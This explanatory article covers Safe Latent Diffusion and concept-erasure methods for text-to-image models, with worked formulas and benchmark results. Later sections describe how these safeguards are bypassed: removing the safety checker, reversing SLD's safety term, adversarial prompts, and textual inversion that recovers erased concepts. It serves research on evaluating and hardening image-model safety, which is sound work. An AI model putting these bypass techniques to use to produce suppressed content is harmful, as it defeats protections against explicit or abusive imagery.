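# Safe Latent Diffusion and concept erasure in text-to-image models

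## How image models are guided, and how Safe Latent Diffusion steers them away from unwanted content

Text-to-image models turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. They learn to do this from enormous collections of captioned images, most of them scraped from the web, so they also learn to draw things their makers don't want, such as nudity, gore, or the style of a living artist. Two families of methods are meant to prevent this without training a new model from scratch. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), published in 2023, leaves the model unchanged and steers each image away from unwanted content during generation. Concept erasure changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it no longer generates a chosen concept.

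Most research on Safe Latent Diffusion and concept erasure uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022 whose weights anyone can download. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of web images with captions. LAION's creators had labelled the images likely to be inappropriate but did not remove them, and neither did Stable Diffusion's developers.

### Noise prediction and guidance

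Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, usually over about 50 steps. It works on a latent, a compressed representation of the image, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. At each step, a neural network takes the current latent and outputs a noise prediction, its estimate of the noise to remove. In training, the developers add known noise to images and adjust the network's weights until its predictions match that noise.

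The prompt comes in through a text encoder, which turns its words into vectors, and then through the network's cross-attention layers, where each region of the latent draws on the word vectors most relevant to it. Given an empty prompt, the same network produces an unconditional noise prediction. Classifier-free guidance combines the two. Write u for the unconditional prediction, p for the prediction with the prompt, and s for the guidance scale:

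guided prediction = u + s × (p − u)

At s = 1 this equals p. Users normally set s much higher, often at 7.5, which makes images follow the prompt more closely but somewhat reduces their variety.

Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* that a prompt for a gentleman without a mustache almost always yields a mustache, because the text encoder handles negation poorly. The usual remedy is a negative prompt, where the user types "mustache" in a second field and the software replaces u with n, the prediction for that text. The formula becomes n + s × (p − n), which moves the image away from mustaches.

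Developers can try to keep out unwanted content in four ways. They can filter the training data, as the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did for sexual images, but this requires retraining the model. They can change the weights of a finished model. They can steer the generation with a negative prompt or SLD. Or they can filter the output. Stable Diffusion comes with an output filter called the safety checker, an image classifier that replaces suspect pictures with black ones. People who run the model on their own machines can remove it with a single option. If they do, the code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the standard software, prints a warning and continues running.

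### One step of Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third noise prediction to the usual two. Its text is a fixed list of twenty unsafe concepts, running from hate and harassment through nudity and blood to drug use, weapons and cruelty. An operator can edit the list. At every step the network now runs on the empty prompt, the user's prompt and the list, giving u, p and n. The guidance formula gains a safety term g:

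guided prediction = u + s × (p − u − g), where g = m × (n − u)

SLD differs from a negative prompt in its factor m, which the software computes separately for each of the roughly 16,000 numbers in the latent. If p − n is at or above a threshold, m is 0 and that number gets ordinary guidance. Otherwise, m is the absolute difference between p and n, multiplied by a safety scale and capped at 1.

The published equation for the cap uses a maximum where it should use a minimum. It reads max(1, |φ|), where φ is the scaled difference, and the pseudo-code in the appendix repeats this. But Schramowski and colleagues also write that they clip the factor, and that a larger safety scale only increases the number of elements set to 1. Both remarks imply a minimum. Koulischer and colleagues restate the rule with a minimum, and the code from MindSpore Lab caps the factor at 1.0. Implementing SLD from the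 equation alone would produce corrections that are far too large.

Take one element with u = 0.10, p = 0.30 and n = 0.50, a guidance scale of 7.5, a safety scale of 1000 and a threshold of 0.01, and leave momentum aside. Plain guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. For SLD, p − n is −0.20, which is below the threshold, so the safety term is active. The scaled difference is 200, and the cap brings it down to 1. Hence g = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, and the guided prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −1.40. The prompt was pulling this element upwards, the unsafe list was pulling it further the same way, and SLD turns it round. (With the misprinted maximum the answer would be about −598.)

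In a second element, n is 0.10 and everything else is unchanged. The difference p − n is 0.20, above the threshold, so m is 0 and the element stays at 1.60. Here g would have been zero even without the threshold, because n equals u. If the unsafe prediction n is 0.20 instead, the threshold keeps the element at 1.60, whereas a correction without it would have reduced the element to 0.85.

With a safety scale of 1000, any difference larger than 0.001 brings m to its cap, so below the threshold m is in practice close to an on/off switch. The rule also compares signed values. If all three predictions in the first example had the opposite sign, p − n would be +0.20, and SLD would leave that element alone even though the unsafe list shifts it by the same amount. The paper's reasoning doesn't require this asymmetry, which matters less as the threshold rises.

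SLD also uses a warm-up period and momentum, which work across steps. During warm-up, it applies no correction, so that the composition of the image can form first. Momentum adds a fraction of the running average of past safety terms to the current one, which strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way. This average builds up even during warm-up. If the correction to an element would be constant without momentum, momentum would eventually multiply it by about 1.4 in the Medium setting below and by 2 in Strong and Max.

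| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum scale | Momentum decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The Weak setting usually removes superficial blood splatter but may leave nudity in an oil painting. Medium tends to cover a nude figure with something like a bikini, and Strong and Max tend to add progressively more clothing, such as a dress.

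Max works almost like a negative prompt. Its threshold of 1.0 includes almost every element, and its safety scale brings almost every m to 1, so without momentum the formula reduces to u + s × (p − n). The formula for a negative prompt is n + s × (p − n), which differs only in the first term. In the worked example, Max gives −1.40 and the negative prompt gives −1.00. Schramowski and colleagues also noticed that the two produce similar images.

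### The I2P benchmark

Safe Latent Diffusion introduces a test set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), made of real users' prompts that lead to inappropriate images. To build it, the researchers chose 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity). They searched for each keyword on Lexica, a public archive of Stable Diffusion prompts and images, and kept the prompts behind the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

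The search matched images rather than words, and many of the prompts look innocent. A standard toxicity scorer for text rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, and a prompt's toxicity only weakly predicted how inappropriate its images were. A blocklist of bad words would therefore miss most of the prompts that produce inappropriate images.

The model generates ten images per prompt, and an image counts as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flags it. Q16 detects inappropriate content in general. It was trained on pictures that people in the United States had rated on a scale from immoral to moral, but almost none of those pictures showed explicit nudity. NudeNet covers this gap, and the team set it to flag only exposed genitalia.

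| | All of I2P | Sexual | Violence | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone | 39% | 35% | 43% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% | 24% | – |
| SLD Weak | 29% | 23% | 36% | 15.81 |
| SLD Medium | 19% | 14% | 23% | 16.90 |
| SLD Strong | 13% | 9% | 17% | 18.28 |
| SLD Max | 9% | 6% | 14% | 18.76 |

Medium does no better on safety than pasting the same list into the negative-prompt field, but it changes the picture less and leaves that field free for the user. Strong and Max beat the negative prompt on safety, Max by half. Since Max and the negative prompt are so similar, the gap probably comes from momentum and the different first term.

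The 9% for Max is hard to interpret because Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false-positive rate is about the same, so a perfectly clean set of images might also score about 9%. Some of the original 39% must be false alarms too. Some prompts also do much worse than the average. Among 25 I2P prompts, the worst is expected to give 96% inappropriate images on plain Stable Diffusion and 60% under Max, though false alarms inflate a worst-case figure more than an average.

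### What it costs in image quality

FID, in the last column, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower is better, and a loss of either quality or variety raises it. It was 30% higher with Max than with plain Stable Diffusion. The other common measure, the CLIP score, uses a model called CLIP to measure how closely an image matches its prompt. The version used here is a distance, so lower is again better, and it rose only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76.

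FID values from different studies are not directly comparable. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, measured 52.11 for the same Max setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their value differs from the original team's probably in large part because they used 1,000 captions instead of 30,000.

Schramowski and colleagues also ran a user study, on the grounds that FID often disagrees with human taste. Paid annotators saw pairs of images, one made with SLD and one without, and chose the better one or said they had no preference. Depending on the setting, they rated the SLD image as better or equal in 62% to 64% of quality judgements. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that users slightly prefer SLD. That figure alone doesn't support the conclusion, because it combines ties with wins, and annotators preferred the original in the other 36% to 38% of cases. A more detailed breakdown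 does show annotators shifting from indifference towards SLD as the setting gets stronger. It is fair to conclude that SLD causes no large loss of quality that people notice, but the abstract's claim of no adverse effect on image quality is harder to reconcile with the FID scores.

### Nudity by nationality, and the case for keeping the data

The same team prompted Stable Diffusion with "body" preceded by a country or nationality, generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. NudeNet found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average and in more than 75% for Japan. The training data had the same slant. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22%.

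SLD at the Strong setting reduced the average rate of nudity to 9.25% and the rate for Japan to 12.0%, so a user who typed "japanese" still ran a somewhat higher risk than average. Steering lowered rates overall and narrowed the differences between countries, but countries with more nudity before SLD still tended to have more after it, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such images from the training set. SLD has no classifier of its own, so its third prediction can steer images away from nudity or cruelty only if the network has learned what they look like. The researchers want training data to be curated and better balanced, and filtered where steering cannot reliably contain a risk.

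Their own tests on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images before training, bear on this but don't settle it. Without SLD, the nationality prompts produced 12% nudity, down from 36% for version 1.4, but the sexual prompts in I2P still produced 29% inappropriate images, against 35%. SLD worked about as well on the filtered model as before, reducing the rate on the sexual prompts to 5%, against 6% for version 1.4. But the filtered model plainly retained a good deal of knowledge of sexual content, and nobody had filtered the text encoder. That SLD would fail on a model without such knowledge remains a plausible guess.

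The authors acknowledge that because SLD relies on the model's own knowledge, reversing the sign of the safety term makes it generate mostly inappropriate images. They also worry about censorship and urge anyone using SLD to state which content it suppresses.

### Later refinements

The long list of concepts turned out to be a weakness. Xiang and colleagues tested SLD on sexual prompts that produced harmful images 67.2% of the time without protection. With only the sexual category in the list, the rate fell to 3.2%. With all the categories it was 48.8%, and with only "hate" it rose to 72.4%, worse than with no protection. They attribute this to each category pushing the latent in its own direction, with the directions partly cancelling when one text represents all of them. For anyone applying SLD to a single problem, the most useful finding is probably that a list limited to that problem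 works better than the full list.

One variant of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) computes a separate noise prediction for each category of harm and, at every step, steers away only from the one that points most nearly the same way as the prompt. With SLD's Max setting, this lowered the rate of harmful images from 12.7% to 10.2% on the I2P benchmark and from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, with hardly any change in image quality. It takes more computation, since seven categories require nine noise predictions per step and SLD requires three. When GPT-4o instead picked the category once, from the prompt, the rates were higher, at 11.6% on I2P and 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench.

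An ordinary negative prompt alters the image even when the unwanted content is absent. Koulischer and colleagues estimate during generation how likely it is that the unwanted content is appearing, and adjust the strength of the guidance accordingly. Their method removes the egg from an English breakfast when the negative prompt is "egg", but switches off when the negative prompt is unrelated to the image. It beat SLD at removing single classes from small image collections, but the test on Stable Diffusion covered only five prompts.

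Negative prompting is also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, showed that adversarial prompts, including strings of apparent nonsense, bring p close to n. The second term in n + s × (p − n) then vanishes, leaving n, the prediction for what the user wanted to avoid. Their remedy starts from u instead, which gives the formula Max reduces to without momentum. They also nudge the latent so that p and n, once close, become equal, and an attack then produces an image guided by no prompt.

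Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, run two generations from the same noise, one for the user's prompt and one for a safe counterpart such as "full clothing", and blend the latents. The method is designed to have a detector choose the counterpart, but their steering experiments used the benchmark's own labels instead, so the results don't reflect the detector's mistakes. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) relies on separate pretrained models, rather than the generator, to identify unsafe content. These models assess the image as it forms, and their gradients push it away from a list of concepts. The method also works on flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models. In principle, it weakens the argument for keeping unsafe training data, because the generator no longer has to recognise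 what it should avoid.

All of these methods are part of the software that runs the model, so whoever controls that software controls them. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for SLD in a widely used library, now marks the pipeline as deprecated, though it still works and defaults to the Medium settings. Setting the safety scale below 1 turns the steering off. A company serving images from its own machines can keep SLD on, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can generate images without it.

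## Erasing a concept from the model's weights

In concept erasure, developers train the model once so that its own noise prediction points away from the unwanted concept, which leaves no separate safety step to switch off. The best-known method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs only the concept's name, not training images.

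### How ESD trains the model

The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other for 1,000 steps. Each step goes like this:

1. The copy in training starts from random noise, with the concept's name as its prompt, and denoises it part of the way.
2. The frozen copy takes this half-finished latent and makes two noise predictions, u with an empty prompt and c with the concept's name.
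3. The software combines them into a target, u − η × (c − u), where η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure.
4. It adjusts the weights of the copy in training so that its prediction for the concept's name moves closer to the target.

If u is 0.10 and c is 0.50 at one element of the latent, the target is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 with η = 1 and 0.10 − 1.20 = −1.10 with η = 3. Classifier-free guidance then enlarges the effect. If the edited model has learned the η = 1 target exactly and its unconditional prediction is still 0.10, its guided prediction at a guidance scale of 7.5 is 0.10 + 7.5 × (−0.30 − 0.10) = −2.90. The original model's would be 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.40 = 3.10. So at η = 1, prompting the edited model with the concept pushes the image away from it as strongly as the original model pushed towards it.

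The target comes from an attempt to make images of the concept less probable. Gandikota and colleagues want a model that generates each image with a probability proportional to

P(image) / P(concept | image)^η

where both probabilities come from the original model. If one image is ten times as likely as another to show nudity, it becomes ten times rarer relative to the other at η = 1, and a thousand times rarer at η = 3. By Bayes' rule, P(concept | image) is proportional to P(image | concept) / P(image). Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image gives

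∇log P(image) − η × (∇log P(image | concept) − ∇log P(image))

At a given noise level, a noise prediction is such a gradient multiplied by a fixed factor, so replacing the gradients with u and c gives the target in step 3.

The formula in the derivation lowers the probability of the concept in everything the model generates, but training directly changes the prediction only for prompts that name the concept. How far the change spreads to other prompts depends on which layers the developer trains.

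### Which layers to train

ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends heavily on whether the prompt names the concept. ESD-u trains only the other layers, which help to draw a car, for example, whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for erasing an artist's style. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of other artists' styles, whereas ESD-x left those styles mostly unchanged. They recommend ESD-u for nudity because many prompts that produce it, including many in I2P, don't mention it. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced the share of inappropriate images on I2P's sexual prompts from 35% to 23%, and ESD-u reduced it to 12%. They also used ESD-u to erase objects.

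ESD-x also weakens a concept under names it was not trained on, but does not fully remove it. The researchers erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", in separate runs and then prompted for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 images on average, down from 79.

### What ESD removed and what it damaged

To test the erasure of nudity, the team generated one image for each I2P prompt and counted those in which the NudeNet detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such images, and ESD-u at η = 1 produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. ESD-u's 1,000 steps of fine-tuning therefore reduced nudity more than training a model on filtered data, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours.

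How ESD-u compares with SLD depends on the measure. ESD-u removed more exposed body parts, but SLD did better on I2P's two-classifier measure, where ESD-u at η = 1 scored 16% on the sexual prompts, SLD Medium 14% and SLD Max 6%. Erasing "nudity" reduced the rate for violence only from 43% to 37%. Erasing SLD's whole list of unsafe concepts instead reduced it to 24%, about the same as with SLD Medium.

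Raising η removes more nudity but also does more damage to the model's other images. The team measured this damage by testing whether a classifier could recognise ordinary objects in the edited models' images.

| η | Reduction in nudity on I2P | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects | Inappropriate images on sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 16% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | 8% |

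Raising η from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but makes the loss of accuracy almost five times as large. FID was 13.68 at η = 1 and 17.27 at η = 3, compared with 14.50 for the original model. The slight improvement at η = 1 may only be because the test photographs contain no nudity.

To test the erasure of artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues ran a study with 13 raters, covering four contemporary artists and one manga series. Raters saw five real works by one artist and a sixth image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Real works by the artist scored only 3.85, and unedited Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). Erasing the artist with ESD-x lowered the imitations' score to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD with the artist's name as its unsafe concept and 2.22 for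 a negative prompt. ESD-x also did the least harm to the styles of artists it was not meant to erase. Imitations of those artists scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with SLD and 2.44 with negative prompts. There were few raters, but the gap between 1.12 and 2.00 is much larger than the margins of error.

Objects were harder to erase. The researchers trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class of object erased, generated 500 images per class, and labeled them with an image classifier. On average, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine. Accuracy on "church" fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model had mostly learned to leave out the crosses. French horns disappeared almost completely (99.6% to 0.4%), but that model's accuracy on the other classes dropped from 75.8% to 49.4%. Because results varied so much between classes, the average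 is a poor guide to how well the method would erase a new one.

Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD removes a concept permanently and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", which would make the weights safe to distribute. These experiments don't test that claim, because the researchers only gave the finished model ordinary prompts and did not try to recover the concept. Kim and Qi repeat the claim in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), describing ESD as making erased concepts irrecoverable, although they also review attacks that bypass erasure.

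### Redirecting to an anchor concept

ESD trains the model to move away from a concept without specifying what to draw instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the developer choose a replacement, called the anchor, such as an ordinary cat for Grumpy Cat or an ordinary painting for a Van Gogh. The method trains the model so that its prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" matches its prediction for "a cute little cat" on the same noisy image. If the anchor's prediction in the earlier example were 0.15, the target would be 0.15 and the guided prediction 0.475, a mild push towards cats instead of a hard push away from Grumpy Cat. Training takes about five minutes per concept. The method also works on memorised images, which are near-copies of training pictures that some prompts produce. Over eight such prompts, the share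 of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. However, a model without Van Gogh's style still painted *Starry Night* when the prompt gave the title. Kumari and colleagues also concede, as the ESD paper does not, that someone with the weights can put the concept back.

The choice of anchor affects both whether the concept is erased and how much other concepts are damaged. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested anchors on 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs and musical instruments. A close relative worked best. Redirecting "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", another breed of spaniel, damaged other classes less than redirecting it to something unrelated or to an empty prompt. A synonym did the least damage but failed to erase the concept. The damage was mostly limited to close relatives of the erased class, but bell cotes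 and oboes, which the original model already drew poorly, suffered whichever class the team erased. It therefore makes sense to check an edited model first on the concept's nearest neighbours and on whatever the original model drew poorly.

### Closed-form editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit only the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn each word's vector into the keys and values the image draws on. Write W₀ for such a matrix, e for the vector of the concept to erase, a for its replacement (such as "art" for an artist's name) and k for a concept to keep. The new matrix W minimises

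‖We − W₀a‖² + ‖Wk − W₀k‖²

summed over all the concepts to erase and all those to keep. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, so a formula gives the answer directly and the edit takes less than a minute. On the same ten object classes as before, UCE left 2.6% accuracy on the erased class, against 12.6% for ESD-u, and kept 79.8% on the others, against 63.2%. It could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of quality, but at 500 the model broke down, with FID rising from about 15 to 72. It is weaker on nudity, which it reduced by 49% on I2P, against 64% for ESD-u. That is what one would expect of a method that only changes how the model reads words. (ESD-u's reduction was 83% in the original ESD study, so figures from different studies don't compare well even when the benchmark is the same.)

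UCE lost its advantage in preserving other objects when Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten classes at once and tested the other five. Their own method, in the last row, searches for a suitable anchor during training.

| | Images without the erased object | Images that show the object to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
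| Kumari and colleagues' anchor method | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Adaptive anchor | 98.1% | 73.6% |

UCE erased the five classes perfectly but did the most harm to the other classes. Developers often check for such harm with a general measure, such as how well images match everyday captions, but this can miss it. In the UCE paper, erasing all ten classes together lowered that score only from 31.32 to 31.02.

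### Flow-matching models

Most of this work used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer open-weight models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, where the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise towards an image. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) calls ESD incompatible with these models because ESD works on noise predictions.

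ESD's target, (1 + η) × u − η × c, also applies to models that predict velocity. On the straight path these models use, the velocity equals (latent − noise) / t, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. Because the target's two weights add up to 1, applying the formula to velocities is equivalent to applying it to noise predictions. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a loss of this kind in EraseAnything, a method for FLUX that also suppresses the model's attention to the concept's words. *GEM* (2026) derives a similar velocity-matching loss from a method that trains on whole generation paths.

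It may not work as well. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares several methods on FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) compares others on FLUX.1 dev. Both count nudity detections in images generated from the I2P prompts.

| | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 602 | 605 |
| ESD | 419 | – |
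| EraseAnything | 360 | 199 |
| UCE | – | 173 |
| BLOCK | – | 153 |
| Reward-based training | 53 | – |

ESD removed only 30% of the detections on schnell, and it did worse on objects. Accuracy fell to 55% of its original level on both the erased classes and the classes ESD was supposed to spare. This may be partly because schnell ran at a guidance scale of 1, which doesn't enlarge the learned correction. At that scale, the prediction in the earlier example would be −0.30 instead of −2.90.

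*FlowErase-RL* introduces the reward-based method in the last row. The model generates a group of images, a nudity classifier and CLIP score them, and training favours the images that score above the group's average. Other batches reward the model for generating good images from unrelated prompts. On objects, the method left under 1% of the original accuracy on the erased class and kept 98% on the others. Even "church" fell to 4.2%.

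Of the original 602 detections, 389 were armpits, bellies and feet, so the drop to 53 does not measure explicit nudity alone. Detections of female breasts fell from 188 to 13, while those of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11, though NudeNet is prone to false positives in that category. The method also transfers poorly to older models. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it cut detections from 743 to 29, but FID worsened from 34.86 to 56.38.

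BLOCK, by Kumar and colleagues, replaces the layer that carries the text encoder's output into the image generator. The replacement is a small network that imitates the layer using many separate features, only a few of which are active for any one word. To erase a concept, the developer finds the features that its words activate and changes them to produce the output for an empty prompt. Preparing the replacement layer takes about 90 minutes for FLUX, and each concept then takes about a second to erase. On FLUX.1 dev, BLOCK did slightly better than UCE at erasing nudity and damaged image quality much less, with an FID of 22.78, compared with 30.71 for UCE and 21.32 for the original model.

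### Autoregressive models

Autoregressive image models represent an image as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Like language models, they predict the tokens one at a time, giving every possible next token a score. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) applies ESD's formula to these scores, where u now stands for the scores under the empty prompt and c for the scores under the concept's name.

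Copying the method directly fails because the model generates a separate image for each prompt. The two images soon have nothing in common, so the difference between their scores no longer isolates the concept. In one test, this ruined the model's images before it had removed the Coca-Cola logo. The researchers instead have the frozen model generate one image of the concept and compute both sets of scores on that partial image. They also train on every token of the sequence at once and match the whole distribution of scores instead of a single best token.

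The method reduced the share of I2P images with nudity on all three models tested, from 17.8% to 5.3% on Liquid, from 7.7% to 1.2% on Emu3-Gen and from 14.4% to 5.2% on Janus-Pro. The Coca-Cola brand, which had appeared in 88% to 99% of images made from prompts meant to produce it, fell to between 0.2% and 5.2%. Gore was much harder to remove, falling from 88% to 39% on Liquid and only from 95% to 78% on Janus-Pro.

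The wording of the concept made a large difference. For nudity, a long description covering related ideas worked better than a short one, and on Emu3-Gen it cut the average detection rate from 27.8% to 4.8%. For Coca-Cola, the short name worked far better. On Liquid, the detection rate was 5.2% with "Coca-Cola logo" and 54.5% with a detailed description of the white lettering on a red background.

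Erasing several concepts together is also difficult here. Shakibania and colleagues merged separately trained edits to Janus-Pro, each for a different object class. With one or two classes erased, the erased objects never appeared. With three classes erased, they appeared in 12% of images, rising to 25% with four and 48% with five.

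## Testing whether an erased concept is gone

Most of the results above come from prompting an edited model with the concept's name, or with prompts that used to produce the concept, and counting how often it appears. A low count shows that those prompts have stopped working. The model may still be able to draw the concept from some other input. The tests that look for such inputs leave the weights alone and change only what goes into the model or what happens while it generates. (Fine-tuning is a separate matter because it alters the model under test, though *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that a little of it often restored erased concepts across six methods.)

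### Learning a new word for the concept

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) tested seven erasure methods with textual inversion, which learns a vector for a made-up word from a few example images. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the vector, so that when the model is prompted with the new word, it predicts the noise in those images as accurately as it can.

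Two of the seven methods have not come up yet. Forget-Me-Not weakens the attention that links the concept's words to the image, and Selective Amnesia retrains the model to link the concept's name to substitute pictures while keeping the most important weights near their old values. Pham and colleagues generated 500 images for each of the ten object classes in the original ESD tests and used a classifier to label the images.

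| | Prompted with the object's name | Prompted with the learned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 77.9% | – |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Kumari and colleagues' anchor method | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| SLD Medium | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |

Ordinary textual inversion failed against SLD and negative prompts, which steer the image away from the concept at every denoising step. It worked once the researchers accounted for that steering when training the vector. SLD's Max setting was the most resistant, but it can also change an image beyond recognition.

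Erased art styles could also be recovered. Fifty raters scored how closely images matched an artist's real work on a five-point scale. The average score across erasure methods rose from 1.31 when the prompt used the artist's name to 3.7 when it used a learned vector instead.

Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented", which slightly overstates their results. With Forget-Me-Not, churches and English springers stayed at 0% after inversion, and chain saws reached only 0.2%. They note that in the few cases where inversion failed, the edited model could also produce poor images for unrelated prompts. A failed recovery may therefore mean either that the concept is gone or that the edit damaged the model.

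### Why the test needs a control

Pham and colleagues assume someone who has the weights and some example images but can't change the weights. This restriction makes more sense as a rule for measurement than as a description of an attacker, since they themselves call fine-tuning the trivial way to undo an erasure. With the weights fixed, any image the model generates must come from those weights or from the new vector.

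The vector itself could plausibly explain why an erased concept reappears, because it is learned from pictures of that concept. If textual inversion could make any model draw anything, we could learn nothing from a recovered church about what the edit left behind. A learned vector can also work better than the concept's name. With SLD on, the vector for chain saws succeeded in 86.6% of images, while the words "chain saw" succeeded in 68.6% on the unprotected model.

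Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on concepts that a model had hardly seen. Their search of LAION-5B found many images of the film characters Sonic and Miles Morales, only a few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset. Inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. They also trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one of them without any zeros. After inversion, that model produced worse zeros than the other.

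Both comparisons rest on sample images rather than success rates, and they show worse results, not complete failure. The ideal control would be a full-size model trained without any images of churches but otherwise like Stable Diffusion. Still, the results make a rise from 0.2% to 60.1% hard to explain by the vector alone. Vectors learned on edited models also produced the concept in the original model, which suggests that the edits left much of the process that turns a vector into an image intact.

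### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two effects an edit might have. Avoidance interferes with how the prompt guides image generation, so the concept's name produces a different image but the model can still generate the concept. Destruction makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. The goal in ESD's derivation is destruction, but its training directly targets only the concept's name, so avoidance is more likely.

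The team erased ten objects and three art styles, one at a time, with seven methods. Besides UCE and the two variants of ESD, they used:

- **Gradient ascent**, which runs ordinary training backwards on images of the concept, so the model gets worse at predicting their noise.
- **Task vectors**, which fine-tune a copy of the model to draw the concept more, then subtract that change from the original weights.
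- **RECE**, which makes a closed-form edit, computes vectors that would bring the concept back, edits those out as well, and repeats.
- **STEREO**, which alternates between searching for inputs that restore the concept and erasing what it finds, then uses the collected inputs in a final round of fine-tuning.

RECE and STEREO are designed to withstand attempts to recover the erased concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last row gives the classifier's accuracy on objects the edit was meant to spare, which would be about 78% for the original model.

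| | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Textual inversion | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Added noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Image begun by original model (5 of 50 steps) | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
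| Image begun by original model (10 of 50 steps) | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Unrelated objects | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 52.8 |

ESD-x and STEREO show most clearly the trade-off between preventing recovery of an erased object and preserving unrelated ones. Textual inversion recovered the erased object in 65.9% of images from ESD-x but only 6.3% from STEREO. However, STEREO also had lower accuracy on unrelated objects, at 52.8% compared with 71.3% for ESD-x.

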